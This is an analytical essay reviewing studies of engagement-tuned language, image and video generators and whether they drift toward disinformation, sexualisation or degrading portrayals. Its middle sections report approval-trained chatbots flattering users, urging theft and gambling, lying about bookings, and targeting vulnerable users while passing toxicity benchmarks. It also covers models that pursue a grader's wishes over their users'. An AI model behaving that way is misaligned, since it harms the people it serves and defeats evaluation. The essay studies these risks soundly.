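El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be as appealing as possible while staying faithful to the source.

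The model wrote two versions of a text for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and 20 simulated people chose which they would buy, vote for or "like". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played all 20 people based on short biographies. The characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever version most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. El and Zou then gave the tuned models 1,024 new items for each job and had a larger model, GPT-4o, check the results for specific faults.

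In the abstract of their 2026 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, El and Zou report a 7.5% engagement boost on social media alongside 188.6% more disinformation. Simulated users chose the tuned Qwen model's post over the original model's 57.5% of the time, so the boost is 7.5 percentage points above an even split, not 7.5% more likes. The absolute rates of each fault also give a different impression from the percentage increases.

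| Texts with the fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% | 1.7%, 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2%, 1.4% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |

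*The "after" columns give rejection fine-tuning first, then text feedback.*

The 188.6% increase is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method, although its posts also became more popular. The abstract's 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour amounts to about three more posts in 1,024. The abstract's election figures come from different models. Llama gained 4.9 points in votes, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation and the 12.5% increase in populism came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points.

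"Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. For example, one tuned model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. That is a bad mistake in a news post, but it doesn't degrade anyone.

Populist language is the closest of the five measures to degradation, but only loosely related to it. El and Zou used GPT-4o to detect charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a candidate could use about hospital waiting lists without demeaning anyone. In the example they print, however, the tuning added an enemy. The original speech called the candidate a defender of the Constitution, while both tuned versions had him opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. El and Zou did not check for humiliation in the speeches or any other output.

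### How far to trust the rise in populism

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Populist language, the measure closest to degradation, rose again, by 22% to 25% for Qwen and 14% to 17% for Llama in relative terms. It was one of the most consistent measures. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

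The repeat also gives an idea of how noisy the results are. The untuned Llama model used populist language in 23.0% of its speeches in the first set of results and 20.9% in the second. That gap is as large as the increase from tuning with the first audience. Populist language rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but its size is uncertain.

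One round of mild selection should produce a small rise. Copying the winner of each pair is best-of-n selection with n = 2, so it can at most double the share of any kind of text. (Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, so either the training changed the model in some other way or the starting figure was low by chance. The starting figure in the second set was 2.7%.) If selection alone raised Qwen's populist speeches from 26.7% to 30.0%, they must have won about 58% of their contests with non-populist speeches. If they kept that advantage for ten rounds and faced no stronger competitor, they would make up about two-thirds of all speeches. The imagined company would complete ten rounds in ten days.

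A provider can refuse this kind of tuning. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media ones.

### Simulated audiences and real ones

El and Zou tested human reactions only to sales pitches. Thirty-eight people compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the tuned version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that a simulated audience can stand in for shoppers, but much weaker evidence about speeches and posts, because a pitch for a product such as a watch case doesn't portray anyone who could be degraded. El and Zou also suggest that real users might punish fabrications, since they have knowledge that a simulated user lacks.

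Simulated audiences may also prefer nasty posts when real audiences would not. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), researchers gave models samples of real people's tweets and had the models reply as those people. Nearly all the models wrote replies more toxic than the person's typical tweet. The study looked at what models write in character, and they might be less extreme when choosing between two posts.

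*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) looked at a social network whose users are all AI agents. Agents that posted toxic material got more engagement than those that didn't. But 80% of the toxic agents got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, so something other than toxicity probably attracted the attention. Comparing only accounts would have wrongly suggested that toxic posts attract more engagement.

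### Training on what is already popular

A model can also learn from popular material without anyone rewarding it for popularity. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) built two training sets from a million public Twitter posts, one of short posts with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and one of long posts with none. They further trained four language models on one set, the other or a mixture, then gave them a multiple-choice personality test about how to act in particular situations.

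Llama 3 8B scored 2.2 out of 100 for psychopathy before this training, 75.7 after training on the popular posts, and 39.7 after training on the unpopular ones. About half of the increase therefore came from something other than popular content. A half-and-half mixture gave 29.4, lower than the unpopular posts alone. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed, scoring 0.3 after the unpopular posts and 1.1 after the popular ones, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

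Xing and colleagues ran software on samples of both sets and found more insults, anger and negative sentiment in the popular posts, but these posts were also much shorter. The researchers tested the effects of popularity and length separately on reasoning, reading long texts and safety, but not on personality, so either could have caused the dark traits. A model that gives callous answers in a quiz may also still portray people respectfully in its writing.

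Training a model on popular posts could produce quite different results from training it for popularity. A model that copies popular posts learns whatever they have in common, including features that did nothing to make them popular. A model trained for popularity publishes its own work and learns from the reaction. It can drop an insult that doesn't help, or find a form of humiliation that no human has posted. The imagined company's nightly loop uses this second method. An operator who trains a model on last month's viral clips starts with the first method, then moves to the second by posting the model's clips and keeping the most popular ones for further training.

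### Chatbots trained on approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to reverse the update because the chatbot had become sycophantic, praising and agreeing with users whatever they wrote. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users who tried the update in advance had liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

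Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced more extreme behaviour in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which behaved well almost all the time because of its safety training. Simulated users rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model on the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process.

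Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users to drink, gamble and steal when that was what they wanted to hear. When a pharmacist was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, it told them this was "more like a temporary loan". In political conversations, it agreed strongly with users however extreme their views. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

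The chatbot's answers varied a little from one conversation to the next, users rated the more indulgent ones higher, and each round of training began from a slightly more indulgent model. A video generator could drift toward degrading clips in the same way if viewers preferred each slightly more degrading version. This weakens the objection that a safety-trained generator would never make a degrading clip for viewers to reward.

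When only 2% of users would reward harmful answers, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them such answers, while behaving properly with everyone else. The training often left its score on a standard toxicity benchmark unchanged. So averages could realistically hide degrading personalised feeds, and toxicity software might not detect them.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In one of them, the chatbot had learned to lie about having booked a ticket. The filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot started talking users out of their trips.

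The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues told the simulated users to reward bad advice. Real people might do so less often, and the researchers concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The experiment shows how training affects a model when users reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how common such users are.

### Models that work out what the grader wants

All these experiments assume that a model learns from rewards it has received. A capable language model might also learn to predict what its grader is likely to reward. Højmark and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained models on invented documents stating that the grader wanted one thing while users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes the models followed. The contrast is necessary because a model told only what the grader wanted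 might assume that users wanted the same. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, later versions of the model followed the grader's wishes more often than earlier ones.

Suppose a language model writes the prompts for the video generator and has learned that watch time is the score. It was trained on a great deal of human writing about outrage and clicks. If it seeks reward, it might try a humiliating scene on the first night because it predicts the scene will do well, without first having to produce one by chance. The prediction could equally be wrong, in which case low watch time would discourage such scenes. If the score also penalised humiliation, the same tendency to seek reward would lead the model to avoid them from the start.

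### When pleasing one person means demeaning another

The chatbots in these studies flatter the person they are talking to, whereas a degrading clip entertains its viewers by demeaning someone else. Telling a user that a dull poem is brilliant is dishonest, but it doesn't lower anyone's standing. So evidence of sycophancy supports the worry about degrading portrayals only where winning approval requires making a third person look bad.

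The most obvious case is a user with a grievance. Someone who describes a quarrel with her sister may well prefer to hear that the sister is impossible. OpenAI acknowledged that its withdrawn update could fuel users' anger as well as flatter them. The political users in Williams and colleagues' simulation included some from the alt-right, and a chatbot can't agree strongly with contempt for an ethnic group without repeating it. The researchers recorded how strongly the chatbot agreed but not how it described other people, so nobody knows how often it repeated such contempt.

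Tuning a model to win an audience can also lead it to attack a rival the audience shares. A candidate in El and Zou's election task could win votes by praising the voters or by attacking their opponents, and in the paper's printed example, tuning added an attack. Members of the rival group may object if they see it, as users in the Twitter audit did. But a user's sister who is discussed in a private conversation never sees what is said about her, so she can't give it a thumbs-down. Personalised media have the same problem because they can keep a degrading clip from everyone who would object to it.

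A clip shown to strangers can't praise each viewer's poem, but it can make viewers feel clever by showing them a fool. That may be part of the appeal of the waiter's accident, and this kind of flattery might be the easiest to produce for a generator that has no information about its viewers. No experiment has tested this idea. Such a generator could also please strangers with a dog rescue, which doesn't require anyone to look foolish.

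### What preference tuning does to women in pictures

Image models provide the closest existing measure of degradation. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with plain requests, such as a photo of a Black woman holding a mobile phone. They left the generator's weights unchanged and adjusted the random noise from which it builds a picture until a reward model gave the result a higher score. They then used software to classify each picture as sexual or not and to measure how much skin it showed.

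The strongest effect came from PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of anonymous people who typed requests into a website and clicked on the picture they preferred. Optimising for it raised the share of pictures classified as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. In some cases, the woman pictured gradually lost her clothes as the score rose. Nobody had asked for that, so it counts as drift in the sense used here. The clicks used to train PickScore are also fairly similar to an engagement signal.

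It is less certain that the pictures were degrading, because the software counted even mildly suggestive images, and some of these may have been no worse than a swimwear advertisement. Still, turning a woman with a phone into a woman in her underwear only because people click on it is close to what Nussbaum objects to in the tennis photographs. PickScore's training data also included sexual material that some users had requested, so the reward model may have learned those users' preferences and applied them to everyone.

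Abdel Magid and colleagues found that VQAScore, which rates how well a picture matches a description, ranked pictures of White people above pictures of Black people when the description was positive and did the reverse when it was negative. A company that used it to choose among pictures would tend to get Black people in the contemptible roles, even if no single picture looked objectionable. VQAScore doesn't predict what audiences like, though, so this bias is unrelated to engagement.

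In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned a video generator's weights with three reward models and counted the men and women in its videos when the request didn't specify either. The requests covered 42 activities, such as baking and fishing. Before tuning, about 90% of the people in the videos were men.

| Reward model used for tuning | Men as a share of people shown |
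|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| PickScore | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% |

These shares follow from the gender-balance scores that Cai and colleagues report. The differences match the biases of the reward models, since HPSv2.0 scores pictures of men higher and the other two score pictures of women slightly higher. To check that the reward was responsible, the researchers built two more reward models, one trained to score men higher and one to score women higher. Tuning on the first gave about 98% men, and tuning on the second gave about 65%. This strongly supports the third premise for video, because the generator produced more of whichever gender the reward favoured.

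The study counts who appears in the videos but doesn't measure how they are portrayed. PickScore increased the number of women in the videos, which would count as an improvement in balance, but in the other study it led to sexualised pictures of undressed women. The two teams used different generators and methods, so their results can't simply be combined, but a model that degrades women could pass an audit that only counted them.

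*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) found pressure toward more flattering portrayals. In the study, 47 people ranked faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. They ranked the faces they found attractive higher, even when comparing two real photographs and even when the instructions asked only about image quality. Attractiveness was also the facial feature most closely linked to the score in four of five reward models trained on human preferences. Generators tuned on such scores made faces younger and more feminine, and sometimes produced an attractive face when asked for an unattractive one.

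This counts against a general drift toward humiliation. If people reward good-looking faces, tuning should steer a generator away from showing anyone sweating, crying or covered in soup. But the participants were judging portraits, and someone who would never choose the soup-covered waiter as the best picture might still watch him for 20 seconds. A flattering picture can also degrade the person it shows, as the results for PickScore suggest. On this evidence, preference tuning of still images is more likely to sexualise women than to make people look ridiculous.

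### The missing experiment

The direct test outlined earlier would need a video generator whose weights researchers can change and a few hundred ordinary requests. Most would involve people, such as a waiter carrying a tray or a girl giving a talk, and the rest would not, so that dogs and motorways could compete. None would ask for anyone to be embarrassed. The researchers would keep one copy of the generator unchanged and tune four others, each on a different score:

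- **Watch time**, the signal in the nightly loop and the one with the least evidence behind it.
- **Shares**, which seem to reward hostility most reliably, at least in politics.
- **Survey answers** about whether viewers want more clips like the one they have just seen.
- **Random numbers**, which have no connection to what viewers did.

The random copy serves as a control because retraining can change a model whatever the data. Llama's psychopathy score, for example, jumped even after retraining on posts that nobody had liked. Only a rise larger than the random copy's would be due to the audience.

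The viewers should be real adults who know they may see unpleasant clips and can skip them. The researchers would assign them to the copies at random and bring in new viewers for each round, so that changes in viewers' tastes aren't confused with changes in the generator. They could also run a simulated audience to test whether it predicts what the real one rewards. To protect viewers and others, all the people shown should be invented and none of the clips should be sexual. The experiment would therefore leave out sexual fakes of real women, which may be the most harmful case.

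The researchers should run at least ten rounds of training and measure after each, because the share of degrading clips might rise for several rounds and then fall as suspenseful ones replaced them. They should also train each copy several times from the start. El and Zou's two sets of results differed by two points before any tuning, and with only one training run per score, the researchers couldn't tell a real effect from a chance difference like that.

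Blind judges would count and grade the degrading clips using the rules already set out. If 5% of the original generator's clips of people were degrading, the researchers would need about 435 clips of people from each copy to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Another copy could adapt to each viewer's history. The researchers should check the worst 2% of that copy's feeds as well as the average, because an average can mask bad behaviour toward a few users, as it did with Williams and colleagues' chatbot.

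Companies that already tune on engagement have the viewers and records to run most of these experiments. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), for example, describes a chatbot optimised for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 development cycles.

Outside researchers could start much more cheaply by rerunning El and Zou's social media task on news stories about people, adding a check for degrading descriptions and training for ten rounds instead of one. El and Zou have released their simulated environments, and all their training and testing took about 75 hours of computing on single graphics processors. If degrading descriptions clearly increased, it would be worth paying for real viewers and video. A flat result would be less informative, because a simulated reader chooses deliberately between two texts, while watch time also includes the seconds people spend on things they wish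 they hadn't seen.

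## Generators already tuned on clicks

Several companies have tuned generators on real audiences' clicks and compared them with versions not tuned that way. Nearly all of this work is in advertising. The companies measured clicks, purchases and revenue, but none counted degrading portrayals. Their rewards can still be examined for what they include and leave out. The closest substitute for a count is a set of human quality standards that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, applied to its advertisements.

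### Meta's advertising texts

Meta has a tool that rewrites advertisers' text. A bookshop, for example, can enter a line about spending the weekend with a new book and get several alternatives. The tool's first models learned by imitating sample rewrites. Jiang and colleagues then trained one of these models on clicks and called the result AdLlama.

To do this, the engineers had to separate the effect of the words from that of the picture and the audience. Many advertisers had already run the same ad with several texts, keeping the image, title and targeting fixed. The engineers paired these texts to train the click-predicting reward model, then tuned the writing model on its scores, with KL and length penalties.

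For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or the imitation model it was built from. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, since the paper's standard error is compatible with an increase of anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more text variations, an average of 19.9 each compared with 16.8.

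Two features of the system would have limited any drift. AdLlama had only one round of training, on past advertisements, so it never learned from reactions to its own texts. Advertisers also had to select a text before it could run. They could choose up to five versions, edit them or ignore them all, and most would presumably reject a line that insulted their customers. However, Meta's delivery system then favoured whichever of the chosen versions performed best, so selection on clicks took place both before and after the advertiser's choice.

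Meta's experiment is close to the direct test outlined at the start, because it compared a click-tuned model with an untuned one and assigned them at random. Someone with access to the roughly 640,000 variations it covered could pick out those that mention people and ask blind judges to count the degrading ones from each model. The judges would also need to see the suggestions that advertisers rejected, since the most degrading may be among them. Texts about books or shoes often mention nobody, so even a set this large might contain few relevant cases.

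### Personalised videos at Kuaishou

A system at Kuaishou has more in common with the imagined company's nightly loop. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe how it makes video advertisements to suit viewers' interests, on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. It works in four steps:

1. A recommendation model reads a viewer's profile and history and predicts the viewer's interests as a string of codes. Some codes stand for content, such as baby care, and others for style, such as pace and mood.
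2. A language model turns the codes and the product details into shot-by-shot instructions.
3. Another language model plans the visuals, sound and effects, and calls on video generators and other tools to make the clip.
4. The system stores the clip and shows it to viewers whose codes match. Making a clip takes about three minutes, so a viewer with no match sees the nearest existing one while a new one waits in the queue.

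The reward for a clip can be written as:

R = F − a · max(0, A₀ − A) − q · max(0, Q₀ − Q)

F is user feedback, which combines observed clicks, likes, saves and purchases with predictions from the platform's ranking models, because real reactions are sparse and slow to arrive. A measures how well the clip matches the viewer's predicted interests, and Q measures the quality of its picture, sound and effects. A₀ and Q₀ are minimum standards, while a and q set the penalties for falling below them. The system adjusts both penalties during training according to how far the clips fall short.

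If F is 0.8, the quality standard is 0.7 and the quality penalty is 2, a clip with a quality of 0.6 loses 0.2 and ends up with a score of 0.6. Clips with a quality of 0.7 or 0.95 lose nothing. Once a clip meets both standards, only feedback can raise its score. The standards are fairly demanding for the model that plans the videos. Each is 1.1 standard deviations above the average before reward training, so about one in seven of the original clips would have met it if the scores followed a bell curve.

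The reward has no term for how a clip shows people. A clip of the jeering restaurant would lose nothing for quality if it were well lit and its music fit the action. If a viewer's history had led the recommendation model to predict mockery, a version kinder to the waiter would match the codes less well and might even lose points under the interest standard. A third standard covering dignity could be added to the formula, but Cheng and colleagues don't discuss one. Their evaluation also omits dignity, using AI judges to assess such things as the opening hook, the music, the subtitles and whether the video follows its instructions.

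The system raised advertising revenue by up to 1.87% over Kuaishou's existing recommender. Only about half of this came from generating videos. The new codes also improved the choice among existing advertisements, which raised revenue by 0.90% on its own.

Kuaishou uses its reward to train the language models that plan a video, not the video generators. This is a more powerful form of the prompt adjustment described earlier, because the model that writes the prompts learns from the audience. It could learn to write prompts for a restaurant full of jeering people, but the video generator might still refuse to make the scene. Kuaishou trained some of those generators itself, so it can also decide what those ones refuse.

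Unlike AdLlama, this system keeps learning. The recommendation model trains continuously on clicks, watch time and purchases, and Kuaishou updates the other models periodically. A small advantage for some kind of clip could therefore build up over many rounds. A KL penalty in the training keeps each model close to a fixed earlier version, which would limit the build-up unless Kuaishou replaced that version at each update.

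The same design could produce entertainment. Cheng and colleagues made the product details optional so the system can also plan ordinary videos, although the only use they report is in advertising.

### A team that held back

Another team at Kuaishou, Bie and colleagues, held off on reinforcement learning for push notifications because idols' names and specific numbers attract extra clicks. A generator trained hard on clicks might name a star who isn't in the video, and the team considered such errors unacceptable. They instead used the reward model only to choose among finished notifications. It may still score those with names and numbers higher, but this can't train the generator to invent them.

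The cautious version raised click rates by 14% compared with the notifications it replaced. Bie and colleagues still hope to use reinforcement learning later, with added checks on content. Cheng and colleagues used it for video advertisements, so the caution seems to have been one team's judgement about one product.

This is the clearest case of engineers limiting the use of a click reward because of what a generator might learn from it. But they were worried about accuracy, which is easier to check than dignity because someone can compare the notification with the video. The company also had a commercial reason to care, since poor notifications lead people to turn them off or delete the app. A notification that invites people to laugh at a waiter dropping his tray could be accurate, and plenty of people might be glad to get it.

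Bie and colleagues also filtered the writer's training examples by a measure of dislike they call the "hate rate". They dropped any notification with a rate of 1% or more, then removed the worst fifth within each topic. This filtering gives some weight to people who object, but little when they are few. If waiters made up 0.5% of the audience and all of them objected to a notification, it would still pass the 1% limit.

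### Clicks and human standards on TikTok

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for TikTok advertisements that adds human standards to the click reward. As at Kuaishou, a tuned model plans each video, and video generators and editing tools carry out the plan. The plan might be to change the music, recombine existing clips or generate new ones.

To find out which videos attract clicks, ByteDance made 12 for each product and showed them to viewers at random. It then paired the videos with the highest and lowest click rates, if each had been shown at least 1,000 times. The reward model was trained on about a million such pairs, but it identified the video with the higher click rate in only 61% of new pairs.

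Some of those winners were probably just lucky. If 12 identical videos were each shown 1,000 times, and each showing had a 3% chance of a click, the highest and lowest click rates would typically differ by about 1.8 percentage points. A slight preference for degrading clips would be hard to see in any one comparison, but a model trained on a million comparisons might still learn it.

The reward includes human standards because a video can attract clicks while being misleading or badly made. TikTok's advertising experts wrote the standards, and annotators used them to compare pairs of videos. The annotators' choices became the training data for a second reward model. In the final reward, predicted clicks count for 60% and the human standards for 40%.

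Bu and colleagues also tried each reward alone. They compared the resulting videos with those from the model before any reward training.

| Reward used in training | Comparisons won on predicted clicks | Comparisons won on human standards |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Human standards only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Training on clicks alone didn't make the videos worse by human standards, and adding those standards to the training lowered predicted clicks by only half a percentage point. This is the best evidence from a commercial system that a generator can be held to human standards with little loss of engagement. It is limited because the reward models used in training also scored the results, so they could have missed any faults that the generator had learned to produce without lowering its scores.

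The standards also cover only style, power to grab attention, coherence, consistency with the product and aesthetic harmony, so a slick video that mocks a customer could do well on all five. Bu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. That makes sense for spotting glitches, but with degrading portrayals it could throw out cases where one annotator belongs to the group being mocked and the other two don't see the problem.

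One of the system's strategies is to look up advertisements that have performed very well and adapt their storylines to a new product, which could help degrading storylines spread. For example, if an advertisement that humiliated a clumsy husband sold one brand of mop well, the model might reuse the story to advertise another brand's frying pans.

### A model that became dull

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a very small language model to write social media posts about news articles, using engagement data from the social network Bluesky. Their score counts a repost as nine points, a reply as four and a like as one, then adjusts for how much engagement the user normally gets. During training, the model earned a reward when its drafts resembled past posts that had done well, and nobody published the drafts themselves.

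In the first long run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After about 100 steps, all eight of its drafts for an article were identical, just the headline and a link. Krishnan and Evans had penalized faults such as repeating the prompt, and a bare headline was a safe way to avoid the penalties. When they added more penalties, the model began copying its own instructions.

This is evidence that tuning on engagement data can make a model's output dull instead of cruel. But the dullness came from the penalties and the training method, since nobody had shown that readers liked bare headlines. Krishnan and Evans warn that a model trained only on engagement might learn to write sensational or controversial posts. Their published comparison uses six articles, on subjects such as a new iPhone and the city of Chongqing, which gave the trained model little opportunity to demean anyone.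 Its posts are mostly cheerful publicity.

### Why advertising may be a poor guide

Advertisers want customers, and a viewer who stops to laugh at a waiter may not want to buy anything, so an advertisement that holds attention through humiliation can still be a bad one. Jiang and colleagues used clicks only as a substitute for purchases, because purchases are too rare to train on easily. On TikTok, reward training raised the click rate by 2.7% and the rate of conversions, such as purchases, by 2.6%, so the extra clicks didn't come only from idle curiosity. An entertainment feed has no comparable check, because the company earns money from the viewing itself.

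Most advertisements are also mainly about the product, and many show no people. A generator tuned on them might therefore learn a lot about presenting discounts but very little about portraying people.

Brand safety, the practice of keeping a brand away from anything that might embarrass it, is another restraint. Advertisers' names appear on their ads, and platforms check ads against their own rules. These pressures probably prevent some open cruelty, but no study appears to have measured how much they restrain a generator tuned on clicks.

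The restraint seems patchy. A bookshop owner can read five lines of text, but nobody at a large brand could watch thousands of personalised videos, and Cheng and colleagues describe no step in which the advertiser approves each one. Some sellers also have little reputation to protect, such as one who opened an online shop last week and may close it next month.

Brand safety protects the brand, which can benefit from a portrayal that degrades someone. For example, an advertisement for a home coffee machine might show a whole café jeering at a waiter who spills a customer's drink. The scene makes going out look unpleasant and the machine look sensible. If few waiters were going to buy the machine anyway, the company might lose nothing by offending them. Advertisers have also long used women's bodies to sell cars and beer, often without harming the brand.

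The absence of reported degradation in these systems is weak evidence that none occurred, because the tests had no measure that would have detected it. Advertising also has restraints that an entertainment feed may lack.

### Video feeds run by AI companies

The imagined company's closest counterparts are feeds that contain only AI-generated clips. OpenAI's Sora was the best known. AP (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was closing the app, which had gone viral the previous autumn and alarmed Hollywood. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the service that let other developers use the model.

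In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI mentioned growing demand for computing power and said the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics. It did not attribute the shutdown to degrading clips. Money may also have been a factor. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, and that its daily users peaked at around a million before falling to less than half that. If the losses stayed at that level, they came to more than $2 a day for each remaining daily user.

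Those figures may help explain why click-tuned video appeared first in advertising. Kuaishou and ByteDance can set the cost of making a clip against the revenue it brings in, and already have the viewers to test it on. A free entertainment feed has to recover the cost from viewing alone, which should become easier as generation gets cheaper.

Meta has continued with Vibes. Social Media Today reported that the first version of the standalone app was available in Brazil and Mexico, and that Meta attributed the test to strong early interest in the feed. According to eWeek, users can scroll through, share and remix clips. A popular clip can therefore lead to many remixes even if Meta never changes the generator. But users choose what to change, so this is different from a feedback loop driven by watch time.

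Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have announced that it used viewing data to train its video generator. No other company that runs an entertainment feed appears to have publicly described doing this either, although a company could do it without disclosing it.

Some of the parts needed to tune generative media on engagement signals already exist. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on records from a Chinese short-video platform to predict whether a particular user would like, share, save, dislike or comment on a video. Four of the seven researchers list ByteDance as an affiliation. The team used this simulator to reward a small model for recommending books, films and local businesses, and tested it only offline.

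A company could use a similar simulator to reward a generator, and could subtract points for predicted dislikes. But the current version would score portrayals crudely. Its predictions averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 67% for the same language model before training. Its input is also limited to a video's title, tags and description. Two clips with the same text, such as "waiter drops tray", would get the same score even if the diners jeered in one and helped him pick up the plates in the other.

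## People and companies that follow the numbers with AI tools

No company is known to train an entertainment generator on viewing data, but many people do something similar by hand, making more of whichever AI-generated clips get the most views (operator selection). These operators rarely have a brand to protect, so their output may show what audiences reward when advertisers' caution doesn't restrict what gets made. Researchers have counted accounts that sexualise women, and journalists have described racist and sexual clips, but nobody appears to have tracked the share of degrading portrayals in any operator's output over time.

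### One account before and after a hit

The journalist Dexter Thomas reconstructed what an Instagram account called FutureRiderUS posted in January 2025. Its owner had been making AI videos of a motorcycle crossing futuristic landscapes, but switched to a different subject after fires broke out in Los Angeles.

| What the account posted | Views |
|---|---|
| Motorcycle videos before the fires | Usually 20,000 to 30,000 |
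| The Hollywood sign on fire | 1 million |
| Firefighters rescuing baby animals | 23 million |
| A firefighter carrying two bear cubs | 45 million |
| A collage of suffering in Gaza | Under 10,000 after nearly a day |

Seven of the fire clips together drew about 94 million views. Influencers told Thomas that Instagram was paying roughly $100 to $120 per million views, which would make those clips worth about $10,000. When clips of firefighters holding baby animals began to draw fewer views, the owner tried animals fleeing on their own, including a swan bleeding on a motorway. The owner next posted the Gaza collage, which showed a woman crying among bodies and rubble. It did poorly, and a few hours later the owner posted a bear eating honey.

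The audience's response seems to have moved this account toward rescued animals and away from suffering people. One flop is weak evidence about what audiences want, since the followers had come for animals. Still, the owner's method has no built-in preference for cruelty. The owner sold it as a $19.99 course, which told buyers to find out what was trending, generate something similar with OpenAI's Sora, post it and repeat several times a day.

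Other operators have done well with harmless nonsense. One creator told Michigan Public (2025) that his income jumped when he added characters from "Italian brainrot", a craze for absurd AI creatures, to his videos. ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) describes Chinese creators who can make more than 50 videos a week. Their hits include "pet dance motorcycle" videos with tens of millions of views.

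### 354 accounts on TikTok

The largest study of such operators comes from the research group AI Forensics. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) watched a few dozen AI-generated posts on a new TikTok account. They then scrolled through the account's recommendations in three two-hour sessions, watching AI posts to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. From the viewing history they identified 383 accounts that posted almost only AI material, and monitored 354 of them daily from 13 August to 13 September 2025.

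Those 354 accounts had published 43,798 posts with more than 4.5 billion views. Only 9,898 of the posts date from that month, though AI Forensics' summary, *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), could leave readers thinking that all the posts and views do.

The operators test material mainly by posting a lot of it. One account published 70 posts in a day. The most-viewed accounts mostly reused a single prompt or slight variations on it, and usually got most of their views from a few hits. Some operators also use websites that supply ready-made prompts. One of these, Yapper.so, shows customers example videos, some with their view counts. One example shows a Black man massaging an elderly woman's neck and then throwing her into a wall. An operator who copies it relies on someone else's idea of what goes viral instead of testing material.

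About two-thirds of the accounts stuck to one kind of content, while only 67 tried a range of subjects. Much of the selection therefore probably happens between accounts, as people start new ones to copy a successful format and give up if they fail. During the month of monitoring, 123 of the accounts posted nothing.

Almost a third of the accounts sexualised female bodies, and some of the figures looked underage. That share doesn't apply to TikTok as a whole, because once the researchers had watched one clip of a certain type to the end, TikTok recommended more of the same. They acknowledge that this biased their sample toward sexualised women. The bias emerged within six hours of viewing, which suggests how quickly a personalised feed can narrow.

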